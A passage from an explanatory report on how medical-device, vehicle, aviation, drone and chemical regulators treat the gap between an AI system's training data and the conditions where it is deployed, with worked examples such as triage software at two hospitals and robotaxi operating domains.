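A situation is critical if prompt and accurate action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. The columns show how much the software's information matters to the decision. Software "drives" management if it helps staff triage patients or guides the next test, and "informs" it if it only adds background to a decision that rests on other things. A program that moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of a radiologist's list drives management in a critical situation, so it belongs in category III. The same program is in FDA's Class II, but the two scales measure different things and cannot be converted into each other. A contemporary note on JD Supra, which carries law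 firms' notices, stressed that the framework did not change legal requirements in member countries.

Neither fact in the matrix concerns training data. A deployer's circumstances have some influence, because the patients' fragility and the users' skill help determine the row. But fragile patients raise the row because an error would harm them more, whether or not the program was trained on data from similar patients.

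In January 2025 the forum returned to the subject with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025), known as N81, which has no new matrix. DLA Piper (2024) explained that, under the draft, makers should first describe the software and its intended use carefully, then characterize the risks on that basis. According to the draft, software mostly does harm indirectly, when wrong information leads someone to a wrong action, so a loss of effectiveness can itself be a safety problem. A coverage gap does harm in this way, so N81 is better suited to addressing it than the 2014 matrix.

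The final version of N81 reminds makers to revisit the risk as they update the software, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff. It also warns against using the considerations as a checklist. N81 is therefore guidance on how to think about a device's risk. A maker that considered coverage carefully under N81 would write a longer risk analysis, but the device's category would not change.

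### Where coverage enters after classification

Special controls for a type of Class II device can be specific about which patients and imaging conditions must be covered. For radiological triage software, the test set must contain enough cases from important groups of patients, including groups defined by how the images were made, such as the scanner or its settings. The maker must be able to estimate performance in each group for the intended population and equipment. The label must describe the patients, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the program may fail. These requirements apply within Class II, and the label comes close to setting an operating limit.

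FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software gives broader advice. It recommends that makers explain how well their data represent the intended population, report performance for subgroups as well as overall, and tell users about the data and their limits. The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began the day before. Even the final version would not be binding.

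All of this happens before sale, when the maker can test the product in only a sample of the places where customers will use it. FDA acknowledged this problem in 2025, when it asked for ideas on measuring how devices perform in real use. In Law's (2025) paraphrase, FDA noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks help to establish a baseline but "are not designed to predict behaviour" in changing settings. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes the request as covering drift in inputs and outputs.

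The maker of a 510(k) device must file for a new review if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining could easily qualify, so a firm that retrains every few months could have to file each time. Congress therefore authorised *predetermined change control plans* in 2022, though Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first ones to 2020. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

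A plan can close a coverage gap. The maker of a triage program might list "extend to scanners from two further manufacturers", specify the films it will collect and the sensitivity the program must reach, and then retrain the program. FDA also allows for local adaptations, where the program comes to differ between hospitals. But the maker has to foresee the change, and the plan has to keep the device within its intended use. A maker doesn't have to write a plan, or extend its program to a scanner just because a customer owns one.

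### The same triage program at two hospitals

Suppose a company uses head scans from Hospital A to train a program that flags bleeding in the brain. FDA clears it through a 510(k), and the company sells it to Hospital A and to Hospital B, which has an older scanner and more patients who have had brain surgery. In one month, each hospital takes 1,000 head scans, 100 of which show a bleed. The program flags 90 of these at A and 75 at B.

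| Place in the rule | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tier criterion | Class II | Class II |
| Requirement within the tier | The maker must test on relevant patients and equipment | The same; the tests need not include Hospital B |
| Reassessment trigger | None | None, unless the maker changes the program or its intended use |
| Operating limit | The label lists A's scanner | If the label omits B's scanner, B is using the program outside its label |

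The program misses 10 bleeds at one hospital and 25 at the other, but FDA puts it in the same class at both. The special controls reduce the harm because a triage program of this type may not remove scans from the queue. The 15 extra missed patients wait their ordinary turn, and a radiologist still reads their scans. They lose time, which matters in a brain bleed, and may lose more if staff have learned to treat unflagged scans as safe.

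Federal law weakens the operating limit because, unlike the AI Act, it lets doctors use a lawfully marketed device on their own patients in ways its label does not mention. A careful hospital would run its own test before switching the program on, but the device's class does not require Hospital B to do so. Later sections cover how often programs do worse at new hospitals.

### Separating risk from applicability

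FDA has a more developed method for judging how far a model's use goes beyond the evidence for it, but the method is for models built from physics or physiology. Device makers often use such computer simulations in place of some laboratory tests. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how far to trust them, and in 2023 FDA issued guidance on computational models that builds on the same ideas. The guidance excludes purely data-driven models, such as machine learning.

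Take a maker of stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open. It wants to know whether a new stent will crack within ten years. Under V&V 40 it goes through these steps:

1. It states the question and the *context of use*, meaning the exact role of the simulation in answering it.
2. It judges *model influence*, which is how heavily the answer rests on the simulation as opposed to other evidence, such as bench tests.
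3. It judges *decision consequence*, which is how bad a wrong answer would be.
4. It combines the two into a *model risk*, and sets goals for the quality of the evidence to match.
5. It checks the code, compares the simulation with experiments, and judges *applicability*, which is how relevant those experiments are to the context of use.

Suppose the maker's simulation closely matched tests of real stents in straight silicone tubes. If the stent is for a leg artery that bends at every step, those tests provide little evidence about the stresses that will crack it, so their applicability is poor. But the model risk is unchanged, because the decision still depends just as much on the simulation and a cracked stent is still as dangerous.

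V&V 40 therefore excludes the coverage gap from the risk level but makes it central to judging whether the evidence is good enough. The risk level still affects how large a gap the maker can tolerate. Experiments in straight tubes might be enough for a low-risk question, such as which of two prototypes to test first, but they would not be enough for a decision to skip bench testing. An assessor can set the risk level at the start, before anyone knows how well the experiments match, and then use it to decide how close the match must be.

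This approach has limits when applied to AI. An engineer can name the quantities that differ between a straight tube and a bending artery, and physics gives some grounds for extrapolating from one to the other. With a neural network, we may not know which features of a new hospital's films matter. FDA has still adopted part of the approach for AI. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs rates risk by model influence and decision consequence, and Covington finds the agency's latest proposal for medical AI conceptually similar to that draft.

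### The two axes of the 2026 discussion paper

That proposal concerns generative AI, models that produce text, images or other content. FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. FDA says the paper is an invitation to comment, not draft guidance, a policy change or a statement of the evidence it expects. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

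The paper contains a possible grid for rating risk. One axis is the activity that the software performs, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives its four positions:

- *Informational, non-directive*: the software reports a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- *Informational, action-directing*: it strongly recommends going to an emergency department.
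- *Action-taking, supervised*: it acts, for example by starting a set of clinical orders, under a professional's supervision.
- *Action-taking, fully autonomous*: it acts alone.

The second axis is the severity of the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Advice can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms win clearance, mentions advice on adjusting insulin as one of FDA's examples of information with serious consequences.

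FDA would look at what a product does rather than how its maker describes it. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. A conversation may begin with general facts and end in instructions, so the agency is considering how to judge realistic conversations as a whole. It may also rate a function as higher risk if users cannot check the result. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists patients and generalist doctors among the users who could raise the risk. Crowell & Moring adds laboratory tests and measurements, whose basis even a professional often cannot verify.

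The grid does not yet define tiers of review because, as Covington points out, FDA has not explained how the grid's regions map onto Classes I to III or how much scrutiny each would receive.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, activity stands in for probability, because more autonomy means less oversight and a greater chance that an incorrect output does harm. That covers only part of the probability, however. A rough breakdown is

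expected harm = P(wrong output) × P(nobody corrects it | wrong output) × severity.

The activity axis mostly affects the second term, and the consequence axis mostly affects the third. A coverage gap affects the first. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice in 3 percent of cases at one clinic and 9 percent at another, where patients describe their symptoms differently. If staff at both clinics miss a fifth of the errors, uncorrected errors occur in 0.6 and 1.8 percent of cases. Patients at the second clinic face three times the risk, even though the chatbot is at the same point on the grid.

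### Open-ended input as a testing problem

FDA recognizes that generative devices have to handle unfamiliar cases. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for its advisers, describes a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a combination of free text, test results and history that its developers may never have encountered. It adds that the training sets are often so large that developers cannot know everything in them. For such a device, nobody can measure the coverage gap directly, and test coverage is the only kind of coverage that can be measured.

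According to the same briefing, openness can make classification itself difficult, because the limits of a device's intended use become unclear if it will attempt many tasks. FDA may then struggle to assign a class. The agency treats this as a difficulty in finding the right class, not as a reason for a higher one.

Reviewers have traditionally relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. FDA's 2026 paper reasons that this may be impractical for generative devices because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency therefore suggests judging a device somewhat as medical boards judge doctors, who qualify without facing every case they will meet. A maker would first run benchmark tests on the finished product, then confirm the results in clinical or realistic conditions.

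Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, and three concern coverage. *Scope maintenance* tests whether the device stays within its intended task when users try to trick it or manipulate it emotionally, or when a long conversation drifts. Refusing too much also counts as failure. *Robustness* tests whether answers stay consistent across repeated runs, rephrased questions and reordered inputs. *Subgroup performance* tests how well the device works across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels.

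Each of these tests is useful but covers only part of the problem. A device can stay within scope and still give poor answers, because scope is defined by the task the maker declared, not by where the model is reliable. Rephrasing a question tests small departures from a known case, but a clinic in another region may see different diseases. Subgroup tests come closest to measuring a coverage gap, but only for the groups the testers included.

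FDA's options for clinical confirmation range from replaying real patients' data to running a prospective trial. Between these is *shadow deployment*, in which the device runs in a live clinic without affecting care. Shadow deployment at the clinic that will use the product would test it on that clinic's own patients. But the amount of evidence would depend on the device's intended use and its position in the grid. Although open-ended input is FDA's reason for changing the methods, it does not move a device along either axis. A chatbot that accepts any question and a form with ten tick-boxes would have the same position in the grid if they gave the same kind of advice with the same possible harm.

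FDA asked for views on whether the grid is useful, so commenters were free to propose another axis.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential question is whether FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely in use. Crowell & Moring says this monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for declining performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

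The trade is attractive for coverage because premarket tests cannot include every future customer, while monitoring takes place where customers use the software. Innolitics, which lobbied for the trade in 2024, argues that a premarket study captures one version of a model on one population, and that monitoring catches failures no such study could predict. The firm sells help with FDA submissions and says openly that the change would save its clients money, but it is right about how little a premarket study captures.

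The first patients bear the risk because they use the device while the evidence is still being collected. Monitoring also can't confirm errors until the true diagnoses are known. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone with early cancer, a monthly review may record only that the patient was satisfied. FDA proposes the trade because open-ended devices are hard to test, so, oddly, the devices with the least certain coverage might reach patients on thinner evidence than a simple image classifier. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly monitoring finds a failure and whether anyone then has to stop using the device.

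Lenz doubts that FDA will go far. An existing guidance already lets makers settle some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after the sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Change control plans would help only in part, because makers can find it hard to specify changes to generative systems in advance (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). The company behind the underlying model may update it when the device maker has planned no change.

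### What commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) had already reported in January 2025 that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, thought FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

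The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, likes the two axes but wants FDA to use them only for managing risk and deciding how much evidence to require. It argues that a device's class and route to market should still depend on the statute and on predicates. It also fears that sharp lines in the grid would lead makers to design products with the boundaries in mind rather than the risk. Both objections would apply at least as strongly to a coverage axis, where a maker could shift its position by choosing a convenient test set.

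The Chamber also rejects the comparison with doctors. A medical examination tests a small part of medicine, and examiners trust the result because long experience shows how people who pass tend to handle the rest. Nobody has comparable experience with a given model, so a good score on one set of tasks is weaker evidence of how it will do on another. The Chamber would have makers test specific tasks and report where the system performs reliably, where it does not, and what remains uncertain. Although the Chamber wants to keep risk ratings separate from classification, such a report would show what the testing covered, and a hospital could compare that with its own patients.

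A proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, a US health-policy think tank, comes closer to taking openness into account. It would focus monitoring on devices that have unpredictable output and a real prospect of causing harm. Devices whose design does not itself make them unpredictable, but whose outputs may adapt through open-ended data analysis, would undergo periodic revalidation if their potential harm were medium or high. The range of data a device handles would therefore help decide the kind of oversight it receives, but only after it is on the market.

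Doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who answers for failures. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients, in a statement about its own comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want makers held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Makers are best equipped to evaluate a model's design and test results, but the maker of a triage chatbot does not know how patients at a particular rural clinic describe chest pain, and the clinic does not know which descriptions the maker tested. Somebody has to combine this information before the clinic can tell how large its coverage gap is, and FDA has so far only asked how to divide that work.

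## How do rules for vehicles, aircraft and drones use operating conditions?

Transport regulators rely much more than medical regulators do on limits to the conditions in which a machine may operate. A robotaxi company in California must design its cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared, whereas a US hospital may lawfully run a triage program on a scanner that the program's label does not list. A machine's maker usually has to test it across the permitted conditions, but the limits seldom refer to the data the machine learned from.

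### Writing an operational design domain

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. BSI, the British standards body, treats defining it as the first step in establishing what a system can do. Its specification, PAS 1883, groups the conditions into scenery, environment (such as weather and light) and moving elements such as traffic. The maker of an imaginary robotaxi might write:

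| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Paved streets in a mapped part of one city | Motorways, unpaved tracks |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Anything faster |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 10 mm an hour | Snow, ice, fog |
| Light | Day, and night on lit streets | Unlit streets at night |
| Traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Level crossings, streets closed by police |

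The car has to be able to check each entry using a map or its own sensors. It can easily compare its position with a boundary on a map, but it is harder to judge whether the rain has passed 10 mm an hour, or whether the officer ahead has closed the street or is just crossing it.

### Levels 4 and 5, and the edge of the domain

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 3, the car drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car handles its own failures without a person taking over, but only within a limited operational design domain (ODD). Level 5 removes that limit, so the car must manage any road and weather that a competent human driver could. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, defines an automated driving system "regardless of whether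 it is limited" to an ODD, so the definition covers Levels 4 and 5.

Levels 4 and 5 therefore differ in scope, which is an unusual way to classify machines. But the levels measure scope coarsely, since Level 4 includes both a shuttle that circles an airport car park at 10 mph and a taxi that serves all of Los Angeles. A Level 5 car would have a wider declared scope than either, but its coverage gap need not be larger if its training were as broad as that scope.

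What a car must do when it leaves its domain depends mainly on whether somebody is there to take over. According to DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, French law requires a system to request a handover when its conditions of use no longer hold or when it expects them to stop holding soon. If our robotaxi has no driver and meets fog, it must reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling out of the traffic lane and stopping. The term for this state in the new UN rules is *mitigated risk condition*. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT, a car with a human fallback must also reach this state if the person fails to respond.

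Stopping the car leaves some questions open. In September 2026 the UK listed some for the UN working group, including what a manufacturer must report after such a stop and how to treat the deactivation of a feature after the car has left its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rule-making, recorded the list.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 uses *type approval*, in which a national authority approves a model before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Each country must write it into domestic law for it to apply there. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley,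 predicts that the United States almost certainly will not do so.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Makers must describe the ODD under headings much like those in the table above, then build a *safety case* for it, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but Sidley found no numerical performance thresholds in the draft. The working group's co-chair told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management,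 the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a proposal on when a maker needs more evidence to use an approved automated driving system in a new area. If the area falls within the bounds of the existing operational design domain (ODD), the maker might not have to modify the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or behaviour in the new area differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the maker would have to amend the safety case.

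If our robotaxi moved to a second city with the same kinds of street, the same rain and the same speed limits, but where cyclists routinely ride against the traffic, nothing in the table would change. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a drafter explains that the guidance has to mention traffic behaviour separately because the ODD contains no definition of it. The proposed guidance would cover the cyclists if somebody noticed them before the move, but it would miss a difference in street furniture or clothing that confused the car's cameras and that nobody had thought to treat as a condition.

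### California's permits

California adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, and they take effect in phases. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires makers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially. Each testing phase is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

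The legal text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires makers to drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", so a company that wants to operate in hilly, rainy areas cannot do all its testing on flat, dry streets. Makers of heavy trucks may drive up to 400,000 of the miles for one phase outside California, in the same or a comparable domain. Makers must also name the conditions in which the vehicle cannot drive reliably and describe how it will react if it encounters them.

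Seven changes require an amended permit before the maker can put them into service:

- a different SAE level
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For most light vehicles, amending a permit requires another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain and an updated safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns makers to allow time for this when planning changes. California is stricter about new places than the proposed UN guidance, because a maker needs an amended permit to enter a new area no matter how closely it resembles the old one.

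The list does not include retraining the driving software, so a maker could replace all of the model's training data without amending its permit, as long as the car, the level and the declared conditions stayed the same. It would still have to validate the update before release. All seven changes on the list concern what the maker has declared or which vehicle it uses, although several, such as a new city or the first winter of night driving, would probably also widen the coverage gap.

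### Aviation

EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sorts AI by how people and the system share the work:

| Level | What the AI does | Example (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Filtering sensor data |
| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide | Suggesting a diversion airport |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Flying a route change that the pilot can override |
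| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone by itself |

A separate scale sets how rigorous the assurance must be, based on how much damage a failure could cause, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent essay on the agency's latest concept paper. An AI system that gives maintenance tips therefore gets less scrutiny than one that helps control the flight. Neither scale depends on how well the training data match the route.

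The agency addresses coverage through the operating conditions, and ties it to data more closely than the vehicle rules do. In ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each line of code to a written requirement, but they cannot do that with a neural network. mefby reports that the concept paper uses declared conditions as a "proxy" for that tracing. Developers define an *operational domain* for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the part that contains the AI. They must then show that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model works on cases it was not trained on.

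A camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway might have an operational domain of daylight approaches to forty named airports in visibility above five kilometres. The developers have to translate these conditions into image properties for the neural network, such as the runway's angle and size in the frame, the brightness, the blur, and the wear on the painted markings. They can then count how many training images fall into each range of these properties. If they find none with both a wet runway and low sun, they can collect some or exclude that combination from the domain. This comes close to measuring training coverage, although only for the properties the developers thought to list.

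It is difficult to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned component. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the agency offers only limited guidance on how to do this.

None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026, adapting the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published the draft concept paper that adds Level 3 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

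Two provisions in the draft come close to tying a system's treatment to its coverage. mefby reports that developers could use off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on how critical the function is. Buyers of such models can rarely inspect the training data, so the limits keep systems of unknown coverage out of the most critical functions, though the drafters may have had other reasons for them. A system shown to make flying safer could also have its assurance level lowered by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. That reduction would depend on evidence of results, which a developer might have gathered over a wide or narrow range of conditions.

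### Drones and the SORA method

European rules divide drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights in the *open* category need no authorisation, and the riskiest ones, in the *certified* category, need approvals like those for crewed aircraft. In between is the *specific* category, where operators normally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. Version 2.5, from 2024, works roughly as follows:

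1. The operator describes the flight: the drone, the route, the height and the conditions.
2. A table gives the *ground risk class* from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Each tenfold rise in population density adds one.
3. Measures that protect people on the ground, such as a parachute, can lower the class.
4. The type of airspace gives an *air risk class*, from ARC-a (almost no chance of meeting a crewed aircraft) to ARC-d.
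5. The two classes together give a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), from I to VI.
6. The SAIL decides how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives and how much proof it must supply.

A drone that is two metres across and flies at 20 metres per second might be used for two jobs, both below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace.

| | Controlled area in the country | City |
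|---|---|---|
| People below | Only those involved in the flight | 4,000 per square km |
| Initial ground risk class | 1 | 6 |
| After fitting a parachute | Not needed | 5 |
| Air risk class | ARC-b | ARC-c |
| SAIL | II | IV |

Without the parachute, the city flight would be at SAIL V. A higher SAIL adds considerable duties. For example, the operator need not show that the drone's design suits adverse weather at SAIL II, but must show this to the highest standard at SAIL IV.

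So the same machine moves between tiers because its surroundings change, which does not happen under the AI Act or FDA's device classes. But the reason is the number of people it could hit. The logic behind the ground risk class is approximately

expected casualties per hour = P(loss of control in an hour) × people per square km × area struck in a crash (square km).

The class depends on the last two terms, and the resulting SAIL determines how small the first term has to be. A coverage gap would increase the first term, making the duties harder to meet without changing the SAIL. If developers trained the drone's landing camera only on summer grass, the drone would have the same SAIL over a snow-covered field as over a green one.

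Openness matters more than coverage here, though indirectly. An area counts as controlled only if the operator can ensure that nobody uninvolved is in it, so fencing off a field both closes the environment and lowers the ground risk class. But an open environment can still have a low class. Nobody can list everything a drone may meet in remote forest, from birds to falling branches to smoke, but the class stays low because hardly anyone lives there.

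### Scoring the environment separately

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a framework that does give the environment a score of its own. Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), whose detailed model dates from 2007, rates a robot on three axes:

- *Mission complexity* covers the number and difficulty of its tasks and how much they need coordinating.
- *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, weather, obstacles, moving objects and obstacles to communication.
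- *Human independence* covers how little the robot needs from people.

Scoring mission, environment and independence separately preserves differences that an average can hide. Suppose a pipe-inspection robot scores 3 for mission, 2 for environment and 8 for independence, while a robot that searches collapsed buildings scores 3, 8 and 2. Both average 4.3, but the pipe-inspection robot works alone in a simple environment and the search robot works under close control in a chaotic one.

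Like openness, environmental complexity describes the setting, not how well a robot's training covers it. ALFUS is also for describing robots and comparing tests, so a high score creates no legal duties. But it shows that assessors can rate a robot's surroundings separately from its autonomy, which a regulator would need to do before using openness to set a tier.

### The fourfold test

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | California | EASA's draft approach | SORA |
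|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier criterion | Coverage plays no part | Driver or no driver; weight | Human role; damage from failure | People below; air traffic |
| Requirement within a tier | Safety case for the declared ODD | Test miles throughout the ODD | Data that represent the ODD | Proof that the drone suits its conditions |
| Reassessment trigger | New traffic laws or behaviour (proposed guidance) | Seven listed changes | Not yet in binding rules | Flights beyond those authorised |
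| Operating limit | The ODD | The ODD, which the car must be unable to leave | The operational domain | The authorised volume of airspace |

If two companies declared driverless taxis of the same weight for Los Angeles, California would require the same permits and test mileage from both, even if one had trained its software there for years and the other had trained in Phoenix. Testing would reduce the difference, because both companies must drive the whole domain before carrying paying passengers, and the Phoenix company would probably find more to fix. The state would then have checked test coverage, but it has no measure of how much Los Angeles differs from either company's training data.

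California does not use the distinction between Levels 4 and 5 to set duties either. Its *Order to Adopt* requires one set of reports for Level 3 systems and another for Levels 4 and 5 together. A car whose maker claimed it could drive anywhere would need the same reports as one confined to a few streets, because the state groups systems by whether a person has to take over.

Declared conditions are useful partly because officials can check them. A police officer can see that a taxi is on a motorway, and a regulator can check a map, but neither can look inside a neural network to see how far a situation is from its training data. Declared limits also work for systems that engineers programmed by hand rather than trained. The drawback is that a system can operate within its declared conditions and still meet something it has never learned to handle.

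### Unfamiliar situations inside the domain

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on a route Uber had chosen for testing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. An operational design domain (ODD) that listed "pedestrians" and "night" would have included this situation, even though the car was not designed to handle it.

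Even a domain with a short description can contain millions of situations. Ten conditions that can each take five values give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations, without counting unusual behavior by people in the scene. Test miles cannot cover them all. Covington calculates that a light vehicle in California has to complete about 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service. If a dangerous situation arises at random once in 100,000 miles on average, the chance that it never occurs during those tests is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter it about once a day.

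The same arithmetic limits what a clean record can prove. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, a standard approximation gives 95 percent confidence only that its crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. Lin and colleagues point out that showing a difference in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles. California's mileage rule is better understood as a check that the maker has tested the car throughout its operating domain than as proof of safety.

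ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or abilities fall short. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

For known hazardous scenarios, developers look for the *triggering condition*, such as low sun on a wet road that makes a camera detect a lane line that isn't there. In that case, they can add a radar, retrain the camera's software, or exclude low sun from the ODD, then test again.

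Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to handle because nobody can write a test for a situation they have not thought of. Developers search for them by driving varied routes, changing many conditions at once in simulation, and studying accidents. Each one they find becomes a known scenario that they can address. They stop searching when they can argue that the remaining risk meets a target set beforehand, but they keep monitoring after release. If new hazards still turn up every week, the search has not gone far enough, but a month without any may only mean that the team has been searching familiar conditions. California requires the safety case to cover the safety of the intended function, so manufacturers have to do some version of this work.

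The UN rules also require makers to monitor their systems after deployment and report safety-relevant events. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so officials are looking for signs that come sooner. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, in which the distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. The data came from human drivers, however, and an automated car might keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front but fail to recognise a person.

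mefby reports that aviation developers could gather data through "shadow operations", which resemble the FDA's option of shadow deployment. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift in the data after deployment. Software that recognises unfamiliar inputs could help in all these fields, because a car can hand over control or stop only if something detects the problem.

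When monitoring finds a weakness, the most direct remedy is to narrow the conditions in which the system may operate. California's DMV can restrict a company's area, road types, weather or hours, cut its fleet, or require a person in the car again. It lifts the restriction once the company shows with data that it has dealt with the problem. After a failure in heavy rain, for example, the DMV can bar a company from driving in heavy rain but let it keep operating on dry days.

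Some newer driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering, which may make it harder to decide which conditions to remove. GlobalAutoRegs records Japan's view that such systems depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy, but that investigators struggle to find out why one crashed. Companies could then enter new cities faster while regulators learned less from each failure. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN's AI group that authorities oversee how companies manage their data, testing and model changes, so that an updated model would not need approval again. The company that retrained a model would then be mostly responsible for noticing if it no longer suited part of its declared domain.

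## How does chemical regulation test whether a case lies within a model's training data?

In chemical regulation, a company that wants to submit a computer prediction in place of a laboratory test must show that its substance lies within the model's *applicability domain*, the set of substances for which the training data justify trusting the model. The company must show this for each substance, so a model can be acceptable for one solvent and unacceptable for another.

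### Predicting toxicity from structure

A *quantitative structure-activity relationship*, or QSAR, is a model that predicts a property of a substance from its chemical structure. Suppose a company needs to know how poisonous a new solvent is to fish. In the standard test, a laboratory exposes young fish to several concentrations and works out which one kills half of them. To build a QSAR, developers collect results for substances already tested, describe each substance by a few numbers called *descriptors*, and fit an equation or a neural network that links the descriptors to the results. A common descriptor is log Kow, which measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in an oily alcohol than in water. A value of 3 means a thousand times more readily.

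Regulators accept some of these predictions mainly to spare animals. According to the European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026), regulatory testing in the EU used over 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, almost 40 percent of them for chemical safety. Article 13 of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to obtain information on human toxicity without vertebrate tests whenever possible (REACHonline, *General requirements for generation of information on intrinsic properties of substances*). The Commission insists that the alternatives protect people and the environment as well as established methods do.

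### The conditions in REACH

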